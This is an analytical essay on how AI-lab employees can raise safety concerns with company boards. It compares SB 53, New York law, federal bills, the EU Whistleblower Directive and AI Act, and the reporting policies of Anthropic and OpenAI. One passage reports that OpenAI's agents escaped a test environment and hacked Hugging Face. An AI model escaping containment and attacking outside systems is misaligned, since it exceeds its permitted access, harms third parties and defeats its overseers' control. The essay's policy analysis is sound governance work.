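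Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended its narrow coverage. He told the Public Press that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protections unfairly against companies, which also worry about trade secrets. This is a fair argument about disclosures to outsiders, but a much weaker reason to keep contractors and most employees out of an internal channel, because a report to the company's own directors reveals nothing to competitors.

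LawAI suggests that limiting the right to safety staff would also likely make the reports better informed. That could matter to directors who have an hour for the subject each quarter. But directors could get the same benefit by having a competent person assess everybody's reports.

The strongest reply is that other employees are less exposed than the critics imply. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reasonably believes that the employer has broken the law and reports it to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, and SB 53 greatly expanded AI developers' legal duties. An engineer outside the safety team can therefore report that the company ignored its own framework or misled the public about its tests. However, such an engineer has no guaranteed access to the anonymous channel, and so no guarantee that directors will see the report.

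### The first year

No court appears to have interpreted section 1107.1 yet, and the state has announced no action over a missing or defective reporting channel. Starting January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymized, aggregated figures each year on the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. These figures will not show how many reports companies received through their own channels or whether directors saw those reports.

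Insiders may be reluctant to go to the government. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of employees at leading AI companies by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. Every respondent doubted that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The article does not give the number of respondents, so the result is only suggestive. If employees generally share these doubts, the internal channel matters more than the hotline.

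SB 53 had its first public test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). An OpenAI employee who had foreseen the hack might also have struggled to report it as a catastrophic risk, because they would have needed reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The employee would have found it easier to argue that the company was not following its framework.

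In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The following month, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend policies on independent verification, auditors inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. The deadline is November 16, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). None of these policies is itself a way for employees to reach directors, although an auditor inside a company could become one.

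How California implements the existing law may matter as much as any amendment. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices the state still faces. That choice directly affects whistleblowers. If a framework promises only to "consider appropriate testing," a company can skipp almost any test without violating it, and an engineer who objects has to argue about catastrophic risk instead of pointing to a violation.

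### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI models, in December 2025. According to the Public Press, New York relies on its existing labor law to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. That law covers employees who reasonably believe their employer's activities pose "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety." This threshold is much lower than California's, and LawAI notes that serious harm to one person can be enough. The law can also protect contractors.

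New York's labor law generally expects employees to alert a supervisor before they go to the government, but it does not require the supervisor to tell the board, and the RAISE Act does not appear to add such a duty. An engineer in New York may therefore be better protected than one in California but have less assurance that a report will reach the board.

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Companies owe those duties to the public and to state agencies, so they can meet them without passing an employee's concern to a director.

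### The federal whistleblower bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither proposal had become law by August 2026. That month, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called Grassley's bill the strongest federal proposal.

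The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring a minimum number of deaths. It would cover reports made inside the company or to the government, and bar agreements that force employees to arbitrate future disputes. The defense amendment explicitly includes contractors. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the "substantial and specific" standard suits uncertain risks better than SB 53's, and note that federal employees have worked under a similar standard for decades.

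The bill is clearly better than California's law on who may report and what they may report. It bans retaliation, but it does not appear to require a company to run a reporting channel or tell its directors anything. The defense amendment, which offers nearly the same protections, would not change that. An engineer who wrote to a manager about a skipped test would have a good claim if the company fired them for it, but the manager could lawfully decide not to tell the board.

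### Federal preemption

SB 53 applies only where federal law does not override it, and there have been several attempts to override it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI laws and threatened states with the loss of broadband funding. California's laws are among the targets of a Justice Department task force, according to Moses, who still listed SB 53 as current law in mid-November 2026. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt since the order and maintains that neither a president nor an agency can override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

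In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on the development of AI models, including SB 53, for three years. According to a document from Trahan's office, the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, with federal standards for transparency, audits and whistleblower protection that state attorneys general could still enforce. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that large developers would also have to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements. The article does not mention any duty to share employees' reports with directors.

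In July, House members drew the FRONTIER Act from the larger draft. It would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither report mentions a requirement to inform a board.

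A duty of care might still indirectly lead companies to tell their directors more, as Delaware law already does, because a company that ignored its engineers would have trouble showing that it had been careful. If Congress replaced section 1107.1 with a broader ban on retaliation and did not copy subdivision (e), more employees could speak up safely, but their companies could lawfully stop sending directors quarterly safety reports.

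## European Union law: reporting channels under the AI Act

European Union law protects more people than SB 53 does and does not require a reported risk to threaten a minimum number of deaths, but it does not require companies to show their directors what employees report. The main rules are in the Whistleblower Directive, which covers breaches in many areas of EU law and, since August 2026, breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Most leading developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice that addresses what boards should oversee.

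### How the channel works

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* requires member states to make private employers with 50 or more workers set up an internal reporting channel. Each country implements the Directive through its own law, so an engineer in Dublin would rely on Irish law. A national law can give employees stronger rights than the Directive does, but not weaker ones.

The Directive protects workers, contractors, shareholders, non-executive directors, trainees, job applicants and former employees. But a company has to open its internal channel only to its own workers, so a contractor may have to go to a public authority instead.

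The report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas that the Directive lists, such as product safety, consumer protection or privacy. It can be a reasonable suspicion about a breach that is very likely to happen, and it can concern conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. Once a report arrives, the procedure has three steps:

1. The company acknowledges the report within seven days.
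2. An impartial person or department follows it up "diligently," which can include asking the employee for more information.
3. Within three months of the acknowledgment, the employee hears what the company has done or plans to do, and why.

These deadlines, which the Future of Life Institute also looks for, are still too slow for a model that ships in three weeks.

The Directive does not define "impartial." A compliance officer who answers to the chief executive might count as impartial when handling a complaint about the research lead, but hardly when handling one about the chief executive. SB 53 requires only a "reasonable" process, so the Directive still provides a firmer basis for objecting if an accused executive's deputy runs the channel. SB 53 is stronger on anonymity, because the Directive lets each country decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports.

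### Whether a report must reach the board

The Directive does not require anyone to tell the board about a report, or even how many reports there were. Its definition of "follow-up" includes both an internal inquiry and closing the procedure, and the feedback goes to the employee. A compliance officer could look into the engineer's concern, decide it has no merit, write to the engineer within three months and never mention it to a director.

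The company must keep a record of every report, so a director who asks should be able to learn something about them. But the confidentiality rule limits what the compliance officer can pass on. Without the employee's explicit consent, nobody outside the authorized staff may learn the employee's identity or anything that would reveal it. If only two people knew that the company had skipped a test, a full description of the problem might identify the employee who reported it. A cautious compliance officer could cite this risk as a reason to tell the board only the number of reports. The company can avoid the problem by asking for the employee's consent, and the Directive does not appear to stop it from appointing an independent director as the impartial person.

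Employees have some leverage because they can go straight to a public authority without reporting internally first. Member states must encourage internal reporting where the company can deal with the problem and the employee does not fear retaliation, but they cannot require it. The authority must acknowledge the report within seven days in most cases and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. Directors would presumably rather hear about a skipped test from their own compliance officer than from a regulator, so they have a reason to ask for reports that the law does not require anyone to send them.

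The Directive also protects employees who go public if they have reported to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. These conditions partly address Joshua Achiam's objection to a similar request in the "Right to Warn" letter, since the authority has a deadline and the employee needs reasonable grounds for claiming an emergency. A court can later decide whether the employee met the conditions.

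### Protection against retaliation

Under EU law, an engineer who is dismissed after making a report only has to prove that they made a protected report and suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and the company must prove that it had good reasons for the dismissal. Under Sarbanes-Oxley and SB 53, the employee must first show that the report contributed to the company's decision, which can be difficult if the company has been careful about what it writes down.

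Employees cannot waive these rights, and an agreement to arbitrate future disputes cannot limit them. A nondisclosure agreement also cannot stop someone from reporting information that they reasonably believe is necessary to reveal a breach.

Member states must penalize anyone who retaliates, hinders a report or reveals who made it. The Directive's list of penalized conduct does not include failing to open a reporting channel or ignoring reports made through one. National law determines whether a company is fined for either failure.

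### How the AI Act came under the Directive

Article 87 of the AI Act is one sentence that applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). It has no start date of its own, so it follows the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026 (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 113*).

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and took effect on July 27. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It did not change Article 87 or the Act's general application date, so whistleblower protection began on August 2. Employees cannot report breaches of the postponed rules until those rules apply.

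The duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A company that skips a biological test and then releases the model in Europe may well breach these duties. The engineer needs reasonable grounds to believe that the company has breached them or very likely will, but does not have to show a minimum number of casualties.

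The law is less clear about reports that employees made before August 2. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), the Commission held that the Directive did not automatically protect reports about the AI Act until then, although it might already protect some that involved product safety or privacy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative argued in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the Act is a product safety law, so the Directive already covered it. An employee who faced retaliation for a report made in the spring of 2026 might still need to show that the Directive applied at the time.

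### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's provider can submit documents and a report in any EU language, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can stay anonymous and still answer questions through a secure inbox.

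Pingen reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. According to AIWI, which advised on the tool's policies, three staff members receive all the reports. AIWI considers the safeguards promising but cannot verify them in practice. The Directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to national authorities.

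The office also runs two complaint procedures, and an engineer could easily pick the wrong one. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that both require complainants to identify themselves. One is only for companies that build products on someone else's model, and the other does not accept complaints about breaches of the rules for general-purpose models.

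Since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, access models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). An investigation would probably get the directors' attention, but the whistleblower tool has no procedure for telling them about a report. The directors might first hear of the engineer's concern months later, from the company's lawyers.

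### What the Code of Practice asks of boards

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, describes one way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of the most advanced models. Zacherl (2025), a vice-chair of one of the drafting groups, reproduces the text in *Code of Practice*.

Measure 8.1 asks companies to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level. The Code presumes that a large company has done this if it assigns four tasks in the following way:

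- **Oversight** goes to a specific committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risks goes to the executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development.
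- **Assurance** goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board or the independent body whether the company's risk management is adequate.

The assurance task comes closest to a route to the board, and it resembles the internal audit team that Schuett proposed in 2023. An auditor who finds that the company closed several engineers' safety reports without investigating them would have good reason to tell the directors. But the auditor's job is to judge the company's processes, and the Code neither requires them to pass on a particular concern nor sets a timetable for large companies. Under Measure 8.2, the board must also monitor whether the people with these tasks get enough staff, money, computing power and access to information.

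Whistleblowing comes up in Measure 8.3, under which companies promise to promote "a healthy risk culture." The measure gives examples of what indicates one:

- staff say in anonymous surveys that they know about the reporting channels and feel comfortable raising concerns;
- people actually use the channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports;
- the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year; and
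- it does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

The survey is a good idea because it could reveal the kind of distrust that AIWI found in its interviews. But these measures are only examples, so a company could leave out the survey or the annual notice and still argue that it has a healthy risk culture. The retaliation example covers information given to authorities, so it offers little protection to an engineer who writes to a director.

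The Code is much more specific about telling the regulator than about telling the board, for which it sets no deadline. For instance, if a company's model leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of the model's involvement.

### Who signed, and what signing means

As of April 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta was not listed.

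A company that signs the Code can follow it to show compliance with the AI Act, which reduces paperwork and gives the company more legal certainty. A company that does not sign has the same duties but must show its compliance in another way. The Code says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Signing the Code gives employees no obvious right to sue, and not every failure to follow it breaches the Act. An employee who reports that a signatory has no board committee for systemic risk, for example, has the Directive's protection only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the company is breaching the Act or defeating its purpose. This would be easier to argue if the company had skipped a test.

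### An engineer in Dublin and a colleague in San Francisco

Suppose two engineers at an American developer, one in Dublin and one in San Francisco, learn that the company has skipped a biological test on a model it is about to release in Europe.

If the Irish company has at least 50 workers, the engineer in Dublin has an internal channel with deadlines, can go to the AI Office instead, and has strong protection against retaliation. The Directive covers breaches at another organization that the engineer deals with through work, so the concern can be about the parent company. But the person who handles the report in Dublin may have no influence over a launch decision in California, and the Irish company's directors may simply be executives of the parent. (OpenAI's policy on raising concerns has a separate appendix for the EU.)

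The engineer in San Francisco can also use the AI Office's tool, but AIWI and Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* both note that the engineer would not have European protection against retaliation. According to AIWI, that protection covers people whose contracts are governed by EU law. SB 53 does not mention reports to foreign regulators. AIWI suggests that Americans may be able to get protection through the SEC's whistleblower program if their information shows that the company misled its shareholders, but this requires a separate procedure and probably a lawyer. Otherwise, the engineer's main protection is anonymity.

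Many of the people who would notice a skipped test work outside the EU. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is based in London, where British whistleblowing law applies instead. Staff at Mistral's Paris headquarters are better placed to use the EU's reporting channels.

The engineer in San Francisco has one advantage, SB 53's quarterly report to directors, if the law covers both them and their employer. The engineer in Dublin probably cannot use that route, because SB 53 gives it to the developer's own employees and the Irish subsidiary is a separate employer. It might be best for the San Francisco engineer to report through the company's SB 53 channel and for the Dublin engineer to write to the AI Office.

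## Anthropic's noncompliance reporting policy

Anthropic has promised to update its directors every quarter on all formal reports that it may have broken its own safety policy, even if an investigation doesn't confirm them. The EU's Whistleblower Directive does not require this. But Anthropic's promise is voluntary, and its executives receive the reports and decide what to do about them.

The safety policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. An executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) oversees it and by default receives reports of breaches. In December 2025 the RSO was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company.

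### Two published versions

In 2024, Anthropic committed to giving staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy's 2025 text describes a process for anonymously notifying the Responsible Scaling Officer, but for a long time outsiders could not read the detailed rules. In its survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic pointed to a short description on its website and said it expected to publish more soon.

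Anthropic published the reporting policy that December. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) described Anthropic as the second major AI company to publish one, after OpenAI, and the first to do so without pressure from regulators or a scandal. The claim about pressure is a little generous, because AIWI had been campaigning since July for companies to publish their policies, and SB 53's whistleblower rules were two weeks from taking effect. But SB 53 doesn't require a company to publish its policy, and four of the six companies AIWI was tracking had not published theirs.

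Anthropic revised the policy internally in February 2026, when it rewrote the RSP, and posted the revision on March 24. Anthropic says the new version expands the reporting channels and lets employees ask informally about possible violations.

| | December 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Updates to the board | Periodic | Quarterly |
| Alternative to the RSO as recipient | The president | A list of senior leaders |
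| Informal inquiries | No separate step | Allowed, but they do not trigger an investigation |

The change from "periodic" to quarterly updates matters most, since "periodic" could have meant once a year. The longer list of recipients helps an employee who distrusts a particular executive. In the December version, a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) went to the president, Daniela Amodei, who is also a director, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister.

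Anthropic redacted parts of the published policy. The visible text does not name an independent director as a recipient, although a redacted passage might.

Anthropic has amended the RSP at least four times since the February rewrite. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and lists no changes to the reporting process. The company's public log, last updated in May, records no later version of the reporting policy.

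### What happens to a report

An engineer at Anthropic who suspects a breach of the RSP has these steps available:

1. The engineer can ask informally whether something might be a breach. This does not start an investigation.
2. To start one, the engineer makes a formal report by email or through an anonymous hotline. AIWI identified the hotline's provider in December as NAVEX, the company whose records Stubben and Welch studied.
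3. Anthropic's Integrity and Compliance team handles the report, which goes to the RSO or another senior leader.
4. Anthropic investigates, documents the report and its findings, and takes corrective action if it substantiates the report.
5. The board receives an update each quarter on reports of potential noncompliance, whether substantiated or not.
6. If Anthropic substantiates a report and finds that it involves a material safety risk, it promptly notifies the board. It may also tell the public.

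The informal step is probably useful, because much of the RSP depends on Anthropic's own judgment and an engineer may reasonably want to know whether something is a breach before accusing anyone. But the engineer could drop the matter if someone replies that the RSP doesn't really cover it. Anthropic may well not count a question as a report, in which case the quarterly update to directors would not mention it either.

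Anthropic's prompt notice to the board could arrive much sooner than SB 53's quarterly sharing, but the company gives it only after substantiating a report. If a model ships in three weeks and the investigation takes four, the directors may hear about the problem after the release. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly but sets no deadline, and the RSP does not require it to hold a release in the meantime. Requiring Anthropic to send directors any report that would be serious if true would work better for urgent cases, though it would cause some false alarms.

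SB 53 is stronger in other respects. It requires a company to share the disclosures themselves with directors, whereas Anthropic promises only "updates" about reports, which could be a paragraph or just a count. SB 53 also entitles the person who made the report to a monthly account of the investigation, while the RSP does not promise that person any feedback.

The same report can qualify under both SB 53 and Anthropic's policy. An engineer covered by SB 53 who wants monthly updates and a chance of prompt notice to the board should therefore explain how the problem breaches both the statute and the RSP.

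### Breaches of the RSP only

Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, and says the RSP "remains our voluntary safety policy." The published reporting policy covers the RSP. AIWI noted that Anthropic handles other misconduct, including violations of law, under policies it had not made public, and called the relationship between the policies "a bit confusing."

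The RSP does not contain a fixed list of tests, so the engineer would have to argue that skipping the biological test falls short of Anthropic's promise to put significant effort into investigating risks and to report its evaluations. The compliance framework may give the engineer a clearer breach to point to, because it sets out a tiered system for evaluating models' chemical and biological capabilities, among others. A breach of that framework may also violate SB 53, which requires Anthropic to have an anonymous channel for covered employees to report it. Anthropic may use the same hotline for RSP and SB 53 reports, but an outsider can't tell from the RSP noncompliance policy whether the same rules apply to both.

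Anthropic also describes both an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its products and a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. These may get a problem fixed faster. But Anthropic's promises in the RSP to update the board apply to reports of noncompliance, so there is no guarantee that a director will see a worrying post in the forum.

The advantage of the limited scope is that the engineer can report a broken procedural commitment without having to show that anyone is likely to die. For example, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and an employee could report a missed deadline.

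The policy may also cover some people whom SB 53 leaves out. AIWI said the December version appeared to cover research partners and organizations that evaluate models, but that it still needed to clarify their exact position. The current RSP refers only to "Anthropic staff." Outside evaluators should ask whether the policy covers them before relying on it, preferably before they have a concern to report.

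### When Anthropic changes the rules

Because the RSP is Anthropic's own policy, the company can change what counts as a breach. It has done this several times and explained why.

In October 2024, after its first year under the RSP, Anthropic disclosed several minor failures to comply. For instance, it had completed its most recent evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model could do. Anthropic concluded that the risk was minimal in every case. Few companies would publicly disclose a three-day delay, but Anthropic responded partly by loosening the rule it had broken. It extended the deadline to six months for a sensible reason, which was that teams had rushed to meet the shorter one and sacrificed quality.

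In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard to a model, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to protect against. It argued that the biological risks came mainly from large numbers of users getting access to an unguarded model, and that few employees were capable of stealing one. An engineer who believed that an insider could steal the model might have had a breach to report before the change, but probably not after it.

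The February 2026 rewrite went further by separating Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. Anthropic had previously committed to keeping the absolute risk from its models at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now reasons that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

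*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, concluded that being honest about constraints is better than retaining promises that the company won't follow in practice. It also raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. Under the rewritten policy, however, some serious dangers that an employee notices may no longer be breaches. For example, Anthropic explicitly says that the public goals in its new safety roadmap are not hard commitments, so missing one is not obviously noncompliance.

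Some firm commitments remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors with a model that can automate AI research, it must delay development or deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. An employee who saw managers ignore this commitment would have a very serious violation to report.

The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the separate body that elects most of the directors. Executives therefore cannot abolish a rule without a board vote after someone reports a breach of it, but the directors may vote without knowing about the report. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so staff may have no time to object beforehand.

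### Executives who screen and decide

The duties of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) can conflict. The RSO approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and receives reports of breaches. A report that Anthropic released a model in breach of the RSP may therefore concern a decision that the RSO approved, based on the RSO's own interpretation of the policy.

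Someone has to screen reports first, and the RSO is a practical choice. The RSO knows the RSP and the models, while a director who runs another company may not be able to tell a serious gap in testing from a trivial one. It would be safer, though, if the person screening the reports had not signed off on the release.

Anthropic has two safeguards against this conflict. Staff must have more than one choice of recipient, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board.

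The second safeguard is weaker than it sounds because the RSP does not require the board member who receives the report to be independent. Daniela Amodei and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, are both on the board, and Anthropic could keep its promise by sending the report to either of them. A report about a release that the chief executive and the RSO had approved together might therefore go to the chief executive.

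The RSP also does not specify when a report "concerns the conduct of the RSO." If an engineer reports that the company released a model too early but names no one, the report might not trigger the safeguard. SB 53's exception for accused officers has the same problem. The engineer should probably name the RSO if the RSO approved the release.

The quarterly updates limit how much an executive can hide from the board, because they must cover unsubstantiated reports too. Even if an update says only that the company received four reports and dismissed all four, a director can ask what they were about. However, the RSP does not specify who writes the updates. If the RSO does, the directors get the RSO's account of complaints that may concern the RSO's own work.

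About once a year, Anthropic must also commission an outside review of whether it followed the RSP's main procedures. A reviewer could test the channel well by checking that the board received its updates and comparing them with the company's records of the reports. But the review covers procedures, not outcomes, so a reviewer might confirm that Anthropic investigated a report without checking whether its conclusion was right.

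### Retaliation and publication

According to SEC figures cited by AIWI, the whistleblower had reported internally first in 75% of successful SEC whistleblower cases in 2021, and in 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. The figures give any company reason to be careful about its internal channel, but they describe different groups, so they don't show how much reporting internally raises the risk of retaliation. Much of the pattern is probably because it is hard to punish someone for a report you don't know about. But an engineer who uses Anthropic's channel under their own name is relying on the company not to retaliate.

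Anthropic promises protection from retaliation to people who report noncompliance, and the December policy described raising RSP concerns internally as legally protected activity. AIWI could not identify the legal basis for that description. A breach of a voluntary policy is not necessarily a violation of law or a fraud on shareholders, so California law and Sarbanes-Oxley may not protect an employee who reports one. The employee might argue that the company's written promise is enforceable as a contract, but could not be sure of winning.

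Under the RSP, Anthropic also will not use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Any non-disparagement clause it does offer must allow them to disclose that the clause exists. This addresses one of the requests in the "Right to Warn" letter. An employee whose report led to no action can still raise the concern publicly, but the policy does not give them permission to publish company secrets.

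Outsiders know little about how the channel performs. In December Anthropic committed to monitoring compliance with its reporting policy and reviewing it internally and externally, which AIWI said no other leading AI company had publicly promised. Anthropic had informally shared some information about the channel's use during an earlier review of the RSP with METR, which evaluates AI models. AIWI wants regular figures on how many reports arrive, how many are anonymous and how often people suffer retaliation. Those figures would be more informative than the policy itself, because employees may not use a channel even if its rules are excellent.

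### Written objections to Risk Reports

The RSP also contains a route to the board unrelated to noncompliance. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report explaining the dangers of its models and why it believes the benefits justify them. Its experts draft the report and ask for internal comments, particularly on weak methods and missing evidence. After the chief executive and the RSO approve it, they must promptly send the report, their decisions and the internal feedback to both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

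An engineer who thinks a test was inadequate can say so in the feedback without accusing anyone of breaking a rule. The objection should then reach the directors with the document it criticizes, which is more useful to them than a line in a quarterly summary. The RSP refers to the "internal feedback" and does not mention summarizing it.

This route also has weaknesses. The directors usually see the feedback after the executives have made their decision. Anthropic does not produce a Risk Report for each release, so a model might be on the market for months before the next report. The RSP does not promise anonymity to people who comment, and employees can only criticize what they are allowed to read.

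Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share the full, unredacted reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, and everyone else with ordinary clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic's reasons were that some information is very sensitive and that the company is growing. Both are fair, and 200 readers is still a lot. But an engineer outside that group may not know that a passage they could have corrected was redacted.

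As an exception to the executives' control, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to risks that competitors are already creating. They could then withhold approval in response to an engineer's objection, provided that they received the feedback before they voted. The RSP specifies when they receive feedback in the ordinary procedure but does not restate that timing for this one.

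### The board, the trust and the founders

The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, described the board as it stood on October 7, shortly before the listing. It had seven seats:

- Common shareholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei.
- Holders of voting preferred shares elected one, Yasmin Razavi.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust elected four. They were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, with one seat vacant.

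The chief executive had the deciding vote if the directors tied. Because of the vacancy, the three directors chosen by the trust could not outvote the other three. If a report about a dangerous release had split the board along those lines, the chief executive would have decided the outcome.

None of the three directors chosen by the trust is an AI safety researcher. Hastings co-founded Netflix, and Liddell is a former finance chief of Microsoft. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis and has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic. His experience is relevant because drug companies regularly drop products because of test results. But all three directors would need someone else to explain a disputed evaluation. The board's safety and risk committee could take on this work, although under the RSP, reports of noncompliance go to "the Board",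 with no mention of a committee.

The trust exists to give some directors a source of authority other than shareholders. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic as outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board over time. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the trustees elect directors through a special class of stock that only the trust holds, and that they can remove the directors they elect. In July, when the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, Anthropic (2026) said that the trustees own no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors.

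The co-founders separately hold a majority vote on most other matters through their holding company. Anthropic disclosed that this power lasts until the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reported that the filing leaves the company some leeway in its public-benefit promise.

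None of this lets a founder lawfully hide a report from the board. But a director who wants to act on a report has to work with a chief executive whose position is unusually secure. Kaplan, who was receiving the reports in December 2025, is also a founder, so an engineer's complaint about a founder's decision may go to another founder.

### Whether reports reach the trust

The RSP does not require Anthropic to tell the trust about reports of noncompliance. The quarterly updates and prompt notices go to the board. The trustees receive Risk Reports with the internal feedback, and since April 2026 Anthropic has also had to brief them regularly on related matters such as training, tests and safeguards. A breach that an employee reported might come up in one of these briefings.

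The directors elected by the trust could pass a report on to the trustees if their confidentiality duties allow it. They may be less inclined to do so if the report suggests that the board ignored a problem. The trustees are best placed to respond in that case because they can replace the directors they chose. They can also demand an external review of a Risk Report, which would be a good response to an engineer's claim that its evidence is misleading.

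Anthropic could easily send the trust the same quarterly update that the board receives. Until it does, trustees have to ask to find out whether staff have reported any breaches.

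## OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy and its safety committee

Anthropic's trust can replace directors, while OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, can halt a model's release. But under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, the company's compliance team decides whether an employee's concern reaches the SSC.

### From exit agreements to a published policy

OpenAI (2026) says it opened its Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting channel, in April 2024. The dispute over its exit agreements broke out the next month. The Information reports that OpenAI has since dropped its non-disparagement requirement, but whistleblowers also complained to SEC chair Gary Gensler in a July 1 letter that the company's nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive.

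A month later, Senator Grassley (2024) asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the company had removed the restrictive terms. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. Requiring permission gives the company advance warning of a report and a chance to block it.

That October, OpenAI (2024) published a three-page Raising Concerns Policy. The timing suggests that the criticism had some effect, although OpenAI's account of the policy's background does not mention the dispute. The policy confirmed that staff could go to the SEC and other agencies. It also forbade anyone at OpenAI to try to identify anonymous users of the Integrity Line, as Staley had tried to identify an anonymous letter writer at Barclays.

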